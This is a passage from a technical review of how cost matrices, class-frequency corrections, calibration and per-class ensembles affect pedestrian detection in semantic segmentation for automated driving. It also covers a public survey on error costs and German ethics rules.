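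Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, set the costs by hand instead. They compared three cost matrices on the 500 Cityscapes validation images, using DeepLabv3+, a strong network already trained on Cityscapes. The "robotistic" matrix gives every mistake the same cost, which yields the Bayes rule. The "altruistic" matrix is designed to protect everyone in traffic, especially people outside the car. The "egoistic" matrix is designed only for the passenger's safety and comfort.

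To keep the matrices small, they sorted the classes into six groups: road; other flat ground; static objects such as buildings and poles; signs and traffic lights; humans, including riders; and vehicles. They also blocked the label sky altogether, since overlooking the sky is harmless. These are some of the costs that involve humans:

| Mistake | Altruistic | Egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| Human labelled road | 1,000 | 10 |
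| Road labelled human | 1 | 10 |
| Human labelled static object | 100 | 1 |
| Static object labelled human | 1 | 1,000 |
| Human labelled vehicle | 1,000 | 100 |
| Vehicle labelled human | 10 | 100 |

When a pixel can only be human or road, the altruistic threshold for labelling it human is 0.1%. The egoistic threshold is 50%, the same as under the Bayes rule. The egoistic matrix disfavours the label human mainly when the alternative is a static object. It penalises overlooking a wall so heavily that a pixel needs a human probability of 99.9% to be labelled human.

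Chan and colleagues then divided the image into regions according to which of road, sidewalk, building or sky is most common at each position. The table gives their results for the person class, excluding riders, in the street region ahead of the car and the sidewalk region beside it. The IoU column can be calculated from precision and recall, because 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1.

| Region | Matrix | Recall | Precision | Implied IoU |
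|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | Robotistic | 94.98% | 89.87% | 85.8% |
| Street | Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% | 41.1% |
| Street | Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% | 67.0% |
| Sidewalk | Robotistic | 93.93% | 88.36% | 83.6% |
| Sidewalk | Altruistic | 99.86% | 39.42% | 39.4% |
| Sidewalk | Egoistic | 54.81% | 95.07% | 53.3% |

In the street region, the altruistic matrix cuts missed pixels from about 50 to 2 per 1,000 real person pixels. It also raises the number of false person pixels from about 107 to 1,429, so each extra correct pixel comes with about 27 extra false ones. This is why IoU falls by more than half. The trade is still worthwhile by the matrix's own values if it weights each false pixel at 1 and the missed pixel at 1,000. IoU treats the two mistakes alike, so it cannot be used to judge whether the trade is worthwhile.

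Chan and colleagues found that the network mostly missed small parts of people who were partly hidden, for example behind cars or around corners. Much of the gain in recall therefore probably comes from filling in people the network had already partly detected. This is less valuable than detecting someone it had missed entirely, although drivers do need to see early when a person is stepping out from behind a parked car. With the altruistic matrix, their maps of whole patches do show almost no completely missed people, but they also show many patches labelled as people where there are none.

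Precision for buildings in the street region also falls, from 81.0% to 22.6% with the altruistic matrix and to 15.2% with the egoistic one. Both matrices penalise mistaking road for a static object much less than the reverse. The altruistic threshold between the two is about 9%, so a pixel that is very probably road can still be labelled as building. A rule meant to protect pedestrians can therefore also cause false detections of buildings in the car's path.

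Chan and colleagues also blended the three matrices in different proportions, and even a small altruistic share has a large effect. If the robotistic costs are all 1, a blend of 90% robotistic and 10% altruistic still makes mistaking a human for road about 100 times as costly as the reverse, so the threshold is about 1%. They chose the numbers ad hoc to show how much depends on them, and they left open who should set the costs and how the extra false alarms would affect the software that plans the car's path.

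### MetaFusion: checking the extra detections

MetaFusion tries to keep the extra people that the maximum likelihood rule finds and throw out most of its false alarms. It works on patches of connected pixels:

1. The software makes two label maps from the same probabilities, one with the Bayes rule and one with the maximum likelihood rule.
2. It looks for human patches in the maximum likelihood map that touch no human patch in the Bayes map.
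3. For each of them it computes 56 measures, such as the network's average uncertainty inside the patch and along its edge, its position, and the labels of the pixels around it.
4. A second classifier, made up of many small decision trees, uses these measures to predict whether the patch overlaps a real human at all.
5. If the prediction is yes, the patch stays. Otherwise the software goes back to the Bayes labels, which it also uses everywhere else.

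The method can therefore add people the Bayes rule missed completely, but it does not fill in missing parts of people already found. Those parts made up most of the missed pixels in the three-matrix experiment.

*Detection of False Positive and False Negative Samples in Semantic Segmentation* (Rottmann, Hüger and colleagues, 2019) reports results for an earlier version of the second classifier. Given one patch that overlaps a real object of its class and one that does not, the classifier ranked the first higher about 88% of the time. A version that used only the average uncertainty did so 78% of the time.

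In *MetaFusion*, Chan and colleagues tested the full method on the Cityscapes validation images with two versions of DeepLabv3+, a light one using MobileNetV2 and a stronger one using Xception. "Human" includes riders. A real human patch counts as missed if the network finds none of its pixels, and a predicted one counts as false if it overlaps no real human. The table also includes a weakened maximum likelihood rule without the second classifier.

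| Network and rule | Missed patches | False patches | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, Bayes | 839 | 865 | 68.4% |
| MobileNetV2, maximum likelihood | 476 | 4,885 | 60.0% |
| MobileNetV2, weakened rule | 631 | 1,644 | 67.5% |
| MobileNetV2, MetaFusion | 553 | 1,606 | 68.0% |
| Xception, Bayes | 679 | 774 | 75.3% |
| Xception, maximum likelihood | 421 | 3,003 | 70.5% |
| Xception, weakened rule | 530 | 1,314 | 74.6% |
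| Xception, MetaFusion | 508 | 1,272 | 75.0% |

With the light network, MetaFusion misses 34% fewer patches than the Bayes rule and loses only 0.4 points of mIoU. It adds 2.6 false patches for each extra real one it finds, compared with 11.1 for plain maximum likelihood. With the stronger network, it misses 25% fewer patches and adds 2.9 false patches for each extra real one.

However, plain maximum likelihood is a weak baseline. The weakened rule replaces each frequency f with 0.1 + 0.9f, which cuts the advantage of a class with a frequency of 1% over one with a frequency of 40% from a factor of 40 to about 4. With the stronger network, this rule does nearly as well as MetaFusion, which misses 22 fewer patches and raises 42 fewer false alarms. MetaFusion's second classifier helps more with the light network, where MetaFusion misses 78 fewer patches than the weakened rule and raises about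 the same number of false alarms.

Chan and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit to the stronger network's higher confidence, which leaves fewer disputed patches to train the second classifier on. High confidence also limits every rule of this kind. If the network gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.01%, even a cost ratio of 1,000 to 1 will not recover the label.

The results provide little information about lone pedestrians because the published counts combine pedestrians with riders. The second classifier relied most on whether a patch had bicycle pixels next to it. A human patch next to a bicycle is usually real, so this measure presumably helps riders more than people on foot.

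### How strong should the correction be?

Newer work mostly applies the correction to the raw scores, before softmax. This is logit adjustment, and *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) gives the usual formula:

adjusted z(c) = z(c) − τ log f(c)

Softmax turns the subtraction into a division, so the rule compares p(c)/f(c)^τ across classes. It is the Bayes rule at τ = 0 and the maximum likelihood rule at τ = 1. When one of two classes is 25 times rarer than the other, the probability threshold for predicting it falls from 50% at τ = 0 to about 17% at τ = 0.5 and about 4% at τ = 1.

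Yavari and Moallem (2026), in *Neural Prior Estimation*, tested a related correction on trained segmentation networks whose internal numbers they kept fixed. Instead of counting pixels, they trained a small add-on to estimate how common each class is from the network's internal features. On ADE20K, a collection of 20,000 images with 150 classes, they obtained these results with DeepLabv3, a predecessor of DeepLabv3+:

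| Strength of correction | Mean class recall | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| One tenth | 58.0% | 42.8% |
| Full | 65.6% | 24.6% |

At full strength, the correction raised recall by 12 points but severely degraded the overall segmentation map. At one-tenth strength, it raised recall by more than 4 points and barely changed mIoU. With a second network, Swin-T, the same kind of correction at full strength lowered even recall, from 56.0% to 32.5%, and reduced mIoU from 44.4% to 12.3%. A simpler correction at one-tenth strength raised recall by 2 points and mIoU by 0.3.

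The small gains in mIoU could be noise, and the paper's two segmentation datasets, ADE20K and a set of retinal images, aren't driving datasets. But the pattern matches the Cityscapes results. A mild correction picks up many of the doubtful pixels and does little damage, and most of the damage comes from stronger corrections.

Class frequency may also be the wrong thing to correct for. *Balanced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that the classes a network neglects are not always the rare ones, especially when the network is applied to a different kind of image from those it was trained on. Its method therefore measures how high the network's scores are for each class and shifts them towards a common distribution. This corrects the network's biases better than adjusting for frequency does, but it still does not estimate harm.

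### Can the probabilities be trusted?

A cost-based rule needs calibrated probabilities. Among pixels with a pedestrian probability of 10%, for example, about 10% should show pedestrians. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*, Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) note that segmentation networks can be overconfident or underconfident, especially near the edges of objects and on images unlike the training data. The decision rules also disagree most near edges.

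Cai and colleagues found that, before refinement, the average gap between their system's confidence and its actual accuracy was 31.2% near the borders between classes and 2.4% elsewhere. Their refinement step cut the gap at the borders to 4.5%. They also report an average gap of 0.12% when each class is a separate yes-or-no question, which is very good but still larger than the altruistic threshold of 0.1%. An average cannot show whether one in a thousand pixels given a pedestrian probability of 0.1% is actually a pedestrian, so a developer who wants to use such a threshold has to check that range directly.

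The simplest repair is temperature scaling. As *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) explains, it divides all raw scores by a single number T, chosen to give the lowest cross-entropy on held-out images. Overconfident networks need a T above 1. Suppose the right value is 2, and the uncorrected network gives a pixel a 0.01% probability of being human when only one other class is possible. The corrected probability is about 1%. With a threshold of 0.1%, the uncorrected network would miss this pixel, even though its corrected probability is ten times the threshold.

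Ordinary accuracy scores would hardly reveal this problem, because a model can have an excellent mIoU and still produce probabilities that are useless for a cost-based rule. Dividing all the scores at a pixel by the same positive number doesn't change which class ranks first, so the Bayes rule gives the same label. When Cai and colleagues varied the temperature in their system, which averages overlapping parts of the image, fewer than 0.19% of the labels changed and mIoU moved by less than 0.08 points, although the quality of the probabilities changed noticeably.

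A single temperature for the whole image is crude when edges and interiors differ so much, as *DA-Cal* (2026) also points out. Local temperature scaling predicts a separate T for each position. More flexible methods can overfit the small set of images used to tune them. Kirscher and colleagues found that such methods can make the segmentation itself worse, and they built versions that cannot change the most probable class.

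They also fixed a flaw in several standard calibration methods. Adding the same number to all of a pixel's raw scores leaves its probabilities unchanged, but it changes these methods' results. Removing this dependence improved calibration in most of their comparisons.

### Counting the same emphasis twice

Favouring pedestrians in both training and the decision rule also causes trouble. Weighted training multiplies a class's ideal output by its weight. If pedestrians had a weight of 10 in training and the decision rule treats a miss as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the effective ratio is 10,000 to 1. The real threshold is then 0.01%, a tenth of what the engineers intended.

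The maximum likelihood rule is especially easy to misuse in this way because many networks already train with rarity weights. If one class is 25 times rarer than another and the network trains with weights of 1/f, its ideal outputs already favour the rare class by a factor of 25. Dividing by frequency again raises the factor to 625 and lowers the threshold for choosing the rare class from about 4% to 0.16%. Chan and colleagues avoided this problem in their Volkswagen experiment by training without weights.

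Weighted training is still in use. *RAHF-Net* (2026), a driving network that combines camera and laser-scanner data, trains with class-weighted cross-entropy plus a second term designed to improve IoU. Dividing out the class weights would not undo the effect of the second term, so it is safer to measure the finished network's calibration on held-out images with the normal mix of classes, then correct it before applying any costs.

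That correction needs a separate offset for each class. A class weight of w adds log w to that class's ideal score, and temperature scaling can't remove this term because it divides all the scores by the same number.

The method must also be able to change the most probable class. For example, with a pedestrian weight of 2, weighted training ranks pedestrian first for the doubtful pixel, although background is more probable. A method that must keep pedestrian first cannot recover the true probabilities. The label-preserving versions that Kirscher and colleagues built are therefore poorly suited to a network with weighted training.

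Even good calibration holds only for the mix of classes on which someone measured it. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) points out that standard calibration does not adjust for a change in class frequencies. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) gives the correction, which adds the following amount to each class's raw score:

log(frequency in use) − log(frequency in training)

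In the Zenseact frames, humans fill less than a fifth as many pixels on rainy nights as they do on average. For a network trained on the overall mix, the formula would divide the odds of human against background by more than five on those nights. That is correct if people are rarer but look the same. Rain and darkness also make them harder to recognise, so the correction could cause the network to miss more pedestrians in the conditions where it is already most likely to miss them. Before using it, engineers would need to check calibration on rainy-night images separately.

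## Asking the public how costly each mistake is

The 2019 experiments with cost matrices did not settle who should set the costs. In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) asked the public in an online survey how costly each mistake is, then applied the answers to a segmentation network. The network found more people near the car, but it also mislabelled more pixels as human and did much worse on other classes. Oddly, the costs set by people who imagined being outside the car protected pedestrians less well than those set by people who imagined being passengers.

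### The survey

Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people gave 5,045 answers to a survey. Each question showed a Cityscapes street scene with one object highlighted and asked how serious it would be to mistake that object for something else. The survey used the same six groups as the 2019 matrices, with road renamed drivable ground. The human group again included riders, and the vehicle group included bicycles and motorcycles.

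Participants answered on a seven-step scale from 1 to 1,000,000, with each step ten times as serious as the one before. A rating of 1 meant the mistake was no worse than confusing a car with a bus, 100 meant "fairly harmless" and 1,000,000 meant "fatal".

The survey randomly assigned each participant to take the view of a passenger or of a road user outside the car. This makes the two groups comparable, but their treatment differed only slightly. Both groups saw the same pictures, taken from a car, and the road-user group had only a written instruction to imagine themselves on the street.

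Chan and colleagues averaged the exponents, not the costs themselves. If one person answers 1,000 and another 1,000,000, their average is therefore about 32,000, not 500,500. This stops a few extreme answers from dominating, but it is also a choice about how much a very worried minority should count. These are some of the average costs:

| Mistake | Passengers | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Human labelled drivable ground | 10^4.74 (55,000) | 10^5.51 (324,000) |
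| Drivable ground labelled human | 10^3.72 (5,200) | 10^4.03 (10,700) |
| Human labelled vehicle | 10^3.18 (1,500) | 10^3.14 (1,400) |
| Vehicle labelled human | 10^3.18 (1,500) | 10^3.50 (3,200) |
| Drivable ground labelled sign | 10^2.96 (910) | 10^2.97 (930) |

Outsiders rated mistaking a human for drivable ground about six times as serious as passengers did. But neither group treated the opposite mistake, taking empty road for a human, as trivial. Passengers rated overlooking a human about 10 times as serious as this, and outsiders about 30 times. The ratio in the altruistic matrix of 2019 was 1,000.

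To test whether the groups really differed, Chan and colleagues compared the variation between groups with the variation within them. They shuffled the group labels a million times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed more than the real ones. This happened in 0.52% of shuffles when comparing passengers with outsiders, and in none when comparing women with men. Women put the cost of mistaking a human for drivable ground at about 450,000, and men at about 40,000.

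These tests probably overstate how certain the results are, because the shuffling appears to treat every answer as independent. Each person gave about ten answers, and answers from the same person tend to be similar. The difference between women and men is so large that it would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but the result for passengers and outsiders is less certain.

All the groups differed much more from equal costs than from each other. On the paper's measure of total difference, the average of all participants differed by 14.4 from the equal costs that the Bayes rule uses, while passengers and outsiders differed by 4.0.

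### What the costs did to a network

Chan and colleagues applied the average costs to a version of DeepLabv3+ that Nvidia had trained, using the 500 Cityscapes validation images. They changed only the decision rule. The results, in per cent, were:

| Costs | mIoU | Human recall | Human precision | Human IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (Bayes rule) | 90.0 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 84.1 |
| All participants | 81.6 | 94.3 | 85.5 | 82.7 |
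| Passengers | 82.3 | 94.6 | 85.0 | 79.9 |
| Outsiders | 81.1 | 93.7 | 86.2 | 82.8 |

With the costs from all participants, the network's recall for human pixels rose by 2.5 points, while its precision fell by 2.7 points. This trade-off is much milder than in 2019. According to the paper's pixel counts, the passengers' costs added about 1.6 false human pixels for each extra correct one. The altruistic matrix added about 27 false pixels for each extra correct one in the street region.

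IoU fell mostly in the other classes, with mIoU down 8.4 points but human IoU down only 1.4. Averaged over all classes, recall barely changed, from 95.2% to 94.4%, while precision dropped from 94.0% to 85.3%.

The paper's text reports that the outsiders' costs gave the best mIoU of any survey group, at 82.3%, but its table lists 82.3% for the passengers and 81.1% for the outsiders. The human IoU figures also don't match the recall and precision figures. A recall of 91.8% and a precision of 88.2% imply an IoU of 81.8%, not 84.1%, and the passengers' figures imply 81.1%, not 79.9%. The IoU figures may come from a different kind of average, so recall and precision are safer to rely on.

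### Why the passengers' costs found more people

Outsiders rated overlooking a human as more serious than passengers did, but their costs gave a lower human recall (93.7%) than the passengers' costs (94.6%). The same reversal appears on a smaller scale between women's costs (94.0%) and men's (94.2%).

Chan and colleagues explain that only relative costs matter. Outsiders gave higher costs both to overlooking humans and to most kinds of false human label, and these increases have opposite effects.

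That explanation is right but incomplete. For mistakes between humans and road, the outsiders' ratio is 30 and the passengers' is 10. If the software could choose only between those two labels, it would pick human when the probability of human was above about 3% with the outsiders' costs and 9% with the passengers' costs, so it would find more people with the outsiders' costs.

The software can choose any of six labels, and the one with the lowest expected cost may be one that is certainly wrong. Suppose a pixel has a 50% probability of being human and a 50% probability of being road. With the outsiders' costs, the expected cost is about 162,000 for the label road, 5,400 for human and 3,000 for sign. Sign has the lowest because participants thought it fairly harmless to mistake road for a sign, and much less serious to mistake a human for a sign than for road. The software therefore labels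 the pixel as a sign. With the passengers' costs, it picks vehicle.

The published matrices give the minimum probability of being human at which the rule labels a pixel human. Each row covers a pixel that is either human or the named class, though the rule can assign it any label. Under the Bayes rule, every threshold would be 50%.

| Other possible class | Passengers | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Drivable ground | 64% | 78% |
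| Other ground, such as sidewalk | 28% | 23% |
| Static objects, such as buildings | 26% | 28% |
| Signs and traffic lights | 44% | 38% |
| Vehicles | 50% | 70% |

Both sets of costs make a pixel more likely to be labelled human when the alternative is building or sidewalk, which probably explains why recall rose overall. Both make that label less likely when the alternative is road, even though that is where participants were most worried about missing someone. The outsiders' costs are also much stricter than the other group's about labelling a pixel human when the alternative is a vehicle. Cyclists and people beside parked cars have many pixels where that is the choice, so this probably accounts for much of the gap between the two groups.

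The same effect may explain some of the lost precision in other classes. With the outsiders' costs, a pixel that is 99% likely to be road and 1% likely to be human is labelled as a sign. Signs fill few pixels, so even a thin strip of these mistakes would greatly reduce their precision.

Some missed human pixels are less dangerous than others, because the car may still brake for a person labelled as a vehicle. But probably no participant wanted pixels that might show a pedestrian to be labelled as traffic signs. Whoever designs a cost matrix has to check all the labels together, because sensible answers to separate questions can still produce a strange rule.

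### People within braking distance

Pixel scores are a poor measure of how many people the network overlooks, so Chan and colleagues also counted people by their distance from the car. They used the evaluation tool by Brüggemann and colleagues, which treats a person as found if the network labels more than half of their pixels as human. They assumed braking distances of 20.6 metres at 30 km/h and 46.5 metres at 50 km/h.

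| Costs | Missed within 20.6 m | Missed within 46.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (Bayes rule) | 90 | 745 |
| Passengers | 77 | 534 |
| Men | 79 | 550 |
| Women | 81 | 599 |
| Outsiders | 82 | 607 |

Using the passengers' costs cut the number of missed people by 28% in the larger zone and by 14% in the smaller one. Of the 211 extra people found, 198 were more than 20.6 metres away. These people are small in the image, so a modest change at their edges can bring them past the 50% mark.

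The miss rate among the 817 people in the smaller zone fell from 11.0% to 9.4%. The rate in the larger zone is uncertain. The paper gives a total of 2,394 people, which would mean the Bayes rule missed 31% of them, but it reports a rate of 18.9%, which implies a total of about 3,950.

These results are better evidence for safety than mIoU, but they still come from single photographs, and a moving car would get many more chances to detect each person. The zones also cover everything within a 60-degree view, including people far from the car's path. The analysis counts missed people but not people detected where there are none. Precision is the only measure of false alarms, and it doesn't distinguish false pixels that make real people slightly too wide from those that create new people on an empty road.

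The paper's comments from industry are cautiously positive. They present the survey as a possible way to learn what society expects from a car's perception. Safety engineers need to know this because they call a risk unreasonable if society's moral standards would not accept it. The comments also say using the survey's costs detects more pedestrians at almost the same false-positive rate. This description is generous, since the passengers' costs raised the number of false human pixels by about 36%. Two of the paper's ten authors worked for Volkswagen and its software company CARIAD, so the comments are not an outside review.

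According to the comments, using such a survey in a real car would also require clearer questions and tests of the whole system, since the software that plans the car's path may correct some perception errors. Another suggestion is to compare the network with what human drivers see, instead of relying only on what people expect a machine to see.

### Who should choose?

Engineers usually decide how serious each mistake is by leaving the default rule in place, which treats all mistakes as equally serious. Chan and colleagues argued in 2019 that this is already a value choice. Few people would defend treating all mistakes equally if it were stated explicitly.

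A whole car shouldn't be judged by its segmentation rule alone, because the labels may not determine when the car brakes. Other sensors may detect the pedestrian, and the planning software may receive the full probabilities instead of the labels. But the planning software then needs its own rule for how likely a pedestrian must be before the car brakes, and setting that rule also involves a value choice.

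Ethicists can expose such choices, but they are unlikely to agree on the numbers. Some judge a matrix by the harm it causes, while others limit what anyone may do to one person for other people's benefit. The trolley problem, in which someone must choose who dies, is also a poor model because it assumes that the facts are known. A cost matrix matters because the car is unsure what it is looking at.

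Regulators have set principles but have not translated them into numerical weights for different mistakes. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote that "the protection of individuals takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations". Its members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop and car executives. The commission's rules put human life above animals and property and require cars to pose "as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". They also make the public sector responsible for guaranteeing safety and call for an independent body to review guidance on programming.

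These principles clearly favour penalising a missed person more heavily than a missed pole. But they don't require finding every pedestrian pixel regardless of the consequences. A car that labelled the whole image as human would miss nobody, but it could not drive. Chan and colleagues therefore argue in the 2022 paper that "as little risk as possible" has to mean a balance.

Unnecessary braking is part of that balance. The 2019 paper calls an unjustified emergency stop a much weaker harm than overlooking a person, which is true of a typical single case. But a car that often brakes hard when nobody is there could injure its passengers or cause a crash behind it. The 2022 paper adds that if false alarms make automated cars unusable, people lose any safety benefit those cars would have brought. Neither paper measures how often pixels wrongly labelled as human lead to braking or how much harm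 that braking does, so the right cost ratio remains unknown.

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving also forbids offsetting victims against one another. Chan and colleagues argue that this need not rule out cost matrices, because a matrix is general programming, set before anyone knows who will be in danger. The commission says that such programming may be justifiable if it reduces the number of injuries.

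However, part of the commission's reasoning is that general programming lowers the risk for every road user equally. A matrix that favours pedestrians might not lower risk equally if it also causes more rear-end crashes. The commission's rules forbid people who create traffic risks from sacrificing those who don't, which gives some support for accepting that shift in risk. The same rules are an even stronger argument against a matrix that protects passengers at the expense of people on the street.

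Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving makes protecting human life the highest priority when a car cannot avoid all harm, and it forbids weighing lives by personal characteristics. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, find that the act leaves hard cases open, such as a choice between a jaywalker and someone obeying the law. They argue that the public sector, not companies, should settle such questions. (Lütge was a member of the ethics commission.) The argument applies at least as well to confusion costs, because they affect every drive, not just rare dilemmas.

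In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a European Commission expert group (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) calls for deliberation that includes the wider public. The group also recommends giving users more choice, which suits decisions about passengers' own data or comfort better than pedestrian detection, because buyers can accept a risk for themselves but not for the people crossing the road.

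A survey lets those people give their views, but the majority can still be wrong. Chan and colleagues warn that following the majority could systematically disadvantage vulnerable minorities. Their sample was also far from representative. Participants volunteered, more than half were between 19 and 24, and only about 3% were over 39. Fewer than 15% mainly walked or cycled. The costs therefore reflect few views from older pedestrians, who may need more time to cross, and none from young children.

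Many participants also found the task hard. The average difficulty rating was 3.04 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant "challenging". Some had trouble with the sliders and the huge range of costs. One said, "I struggled to empathize with an AI." Others said they understood the questions only after answering several.

A larger and more representative sample would fix only some of these problems. Participants would still choose numbers without seeing the results, and the outsiders' costs show how far those results can be from what people presumably intended. Chan and colleagues suggest showing participants maps of which people the system would detect or miss under each set of costs. Participants could then choose between outcomes, such as 70 fewer missed pedestrians in exchange for a stated number of false alarms, and leave engineers to find the costs that produce them.

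## Separate models for separate classes: experiments on Zenseact data, 2026

Loss weights and decision rules make a single network favour pedestrians, usually at the expense of other classes. A developer can also train a separate network for each class and combine the results. Tahves and colleagues tried this in May 2026 on street scenes from the Zenseact Open Dataset, and reported higher IoU for people, vehicles and signs. The gain for signs looks real, but the gain for people almost disappears against a fairer baseline. The combined system also processes little more than a third as many frames per second.

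### Turning boxes into pixel labels

The Zenseact dataset marks people, vehicles and signs with rectangular boxes, but it has no pixel labels for them. Tahves and colleagues made the labels with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network from Meta that can outline the object inside a box:

1. The software drops boxes that look like errors or are too small. The minimum size is 30 pixels for vehicles and 15 for signs, pedestrians and cyclists.
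2. If two boxes of the same class overlap a lot, it keeps the larger one. It then keeps at most the 75 largest boxes in each frame.
3. SAM outlines the object in each box.
4. Where outlines of different classes overlap, the contested pixels go to pedestrians and cyclists first, ahead of signs and vehicles.
5. All pixels outside the outlines become background.

Tahves and colleagues ran more than 100,000 frames through this software, looked at 6,400 of the results and kept the 2,300 that had no major errors.

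The priority rule in step 4 builds class emphasis into the labels, which often helps. SAM's outline of a parked car may include a person standing in front of it, and the rule labels that person's pixels as human. But the outline of a person behind a car can spill onto the bonnet, and then the rule labels part of the car as human. A network that correctly labels those pixels as vehicle loses points in both classes. The same labels train and score every network in the study, so these errors don't show up in the IoU figures. Tahves and colleagues do not report how many pixels fell within overlapping outlines.

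The size limit in step 1 can work against pedestrians. A person whose box is too small is labelled as background, so a network that detects this person is marked as raising a false alarm. In *CLFTv2*, a follow-up from September, Tahves, Bellone and Sell (2026) add that the software rejects outlines more often when objects are partly hidden or cut off. The scores are therefore little guide to performance on distant or half-hidden pedestrians, who are among the hardest to detect.

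In a separate test, Tahves and colleagues used SAM to correct labels that people had drawn by hand. The images came from Iseauto, an Estonian self-driving test vehicle. The software added pixels at the edge of an object where SAM saw more of the object, and removed pixels where SAM saw background, up to a fixed limit. These are the IoU scores with camera images alone, in per cent:

| Condition | Human | Vehicle |
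|---|---|---|
| Night, dry | 53.1 → 54.5 | 74.9 → 74.2 |
| Day, rain | 52.3 → 55.2 | 78.4 → 79.0 |
| Night, rain | 41.4 → 46.7 | 60.7 → 59.4 |
| Average | 48.9 → 52.1 | 71.3 → 70.9 |

Human IoU rose by 3.2 points on average and vehicle IoU fell by 0.4, although the correction is the same for both classes. People probably gain more because they are small. If an outline is one pixel too tight on every side, a person filling a 20-by-20-pixel square loses 19% of their area, while a vehicle filling a 100-by-100-pixel square loses 4%.

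This way of helping pedestrians adds nothing to the car's computing load. But Tahves and colleagues do not state whether they scored both versions against the same labels. If they scored each network against its own labels, some of the gain could come from SAM's outlines being easier to predict.

### One network per class

The main experiment used CLFT-Hybrid, a network that combines camera images with laser-scanner measurements. Tahves and colleagues trained specialised versions for single classes and for pairs of classes, leaving the other classes out of the loss so that training rewarded accuracy only on the chosen ones. They then built an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks. The table gives IoU in per cent. "Human" includes cyclists throughout the Zenseact results.

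| Classes in training | Human | Vehicle | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (baseline) | 33.6 | 65.4 | 29.7 |
| Human only | 38.0 | – | – |
| Vehicle only | – | 70.4 | – |
| Sign only | – | – | 43.5 |
| Vehicle and human | 37.3 | 69.5 | – |
| Sign and human | 40.2 | – | 41.6 |
| Vehicle and sign | – | 71.0 | 41.7 |
| Ensemble | 39.2 | 70.8 | 44.0 |

Every specialised network beats the baseline, and the ensemble beats it by 5.6 points for people, 5.4 for vehicles and 14.3 for signs. Tahves and colleagues suggest that a shared network represents classes poorly when they provide little training signal.

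The specialised networks' results don't fit that explanation very well. If training on other classes lowered human IoU, the human-only network should score highest, but the network for signs and people scores 2.2 points higher. DeepLabV3+ shows the opposite order, with a human IoU of 30.2% when trained on people alone and 28.1% when trained on people and signs. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two may well be chance.

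The ensemble evidently runs three complete networks, although Tahves and colleagues call it "parameter-merged", which could suggest a single network with blended parameters. It has 382.8 million parameters, exactly three times the 127.6 million of CLFT-Hybrid, and needs three times as many calculations. On a desktop graphics card, it processes 10.3 frames per second, compared with 27.8 for the baseline. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1.35 metres between frames with the ensemble and 0.5 metres with the baseline. Tahves and colleagues conclude that the ensemble's speed limits its use in real-time driving.

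Separate networks don't remove the competition between classes either, because the human network and the vehicle network can each assign the same pixel to their own class. Tahves and colleagues do not describe how they resolve these conflicts.

In experiments on medical images, *One model to use them all* (2024) reports that an ensemble of single-class models wrongly mixed several classes within one structure, and that a single model with full labels for all the classes scored best on every class. On the Zenseact frames, though, the ensemble did slightly better than the single-class networks in all three classes. One possible reason is that competition between the networks lets a confident vehicle network overrule a false human label.

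### A baseline from rainy days

A more serious problem with the comparison is that the baseline scores of 33.6, 65.4 and 29.7 are identical to those Tahves and colleagues list elsewhere for CLFT-Hybrid on rainy days. Only 234 of the 2,300 frames show rainy days, so the validation set would contain about 58 of them. On fair days the same network scores 39.1% for people, better than the human-only network's 38.0%.

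Another table in the paper presents the rainy-day figures as results for the whole validation set, which is hard to reconcile with the scores by weather. The IoU for people over a mixed set of images is an average of the IoUs in its parts, weighted by the number of pixels in each part that are human or predicted to be human. Fair days contain 82% of all human pixels, so the overall score should be close to the fair-day score. Using each condition's share of the true pixels in each class as an approximate weight gives overall IoUs of about 38.5% for people, 68.5% for vehicles and 35.0% for signs.

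In the September paper, Tahves and colleagues trained CLFT-Hybrid again on the same 2,300 frames, which provides another baseline. They used different training settings and averaged the ten best checkpoints (saved versions of the network) instead of reporting only the best.

| CLFT-Hybrid | Human | Vehicle | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published baseline (rainy days) | 33.6 | 65.4 | 29.7 |
| Fair days | 39.1 | 70.0 | 35.1 |
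| All weather, estimated | 38.5 | 68.5 | 35.0 |
| September rerun, all weather | 36.0 | 66.9 | 34.5 |
| Single-class networks | 38.0 | 70.4 | 43.5 |
| Ensemble | 39.2 | 70.8 | 44.0 |

The human-only network therefore scores between 1.1 points below and 2.0 points above these alternative baselines, and the ensemble scores 0.1 to 3.2 points above them for people. Only signs improve by a wide margin over every baseline, by at least 8 points with both the sign-only network and the ensemble.

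The DeepLabV3+ results are similar. The human-only version beats the published baseline, which comes from fair days, by 6.7 points. But the September rerun, trained on all classes, reached 29.1% for people and 60.2% for vehicles, compared with 30.2% and 60.2% for the single-class versions from May. Measured against the rerun, the gain shrinks to 1.1 points for people and disappears for vehicles, while the sign-only version is still 6.0 points ahead.

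The rerun also suggests how uncertain the rainy-day scores are. CLFT-Hybrid's mIoU on rainy days was 42.9% in May and 48.5% in September, a change as large as the reported gain for people. The network did worse on rainy days than on fair ones in May, but the reverse was true in September.

Hand-picking the frames adds to the doubt, because a specialised network might help either more or less on the rejected frames than on the accepted ones. Tahves and colleagues accepted only the 36% of inspected frames where SAM drew clean outlines, and SAM tends to fail on small or hidden objects and in cluttered scenes.

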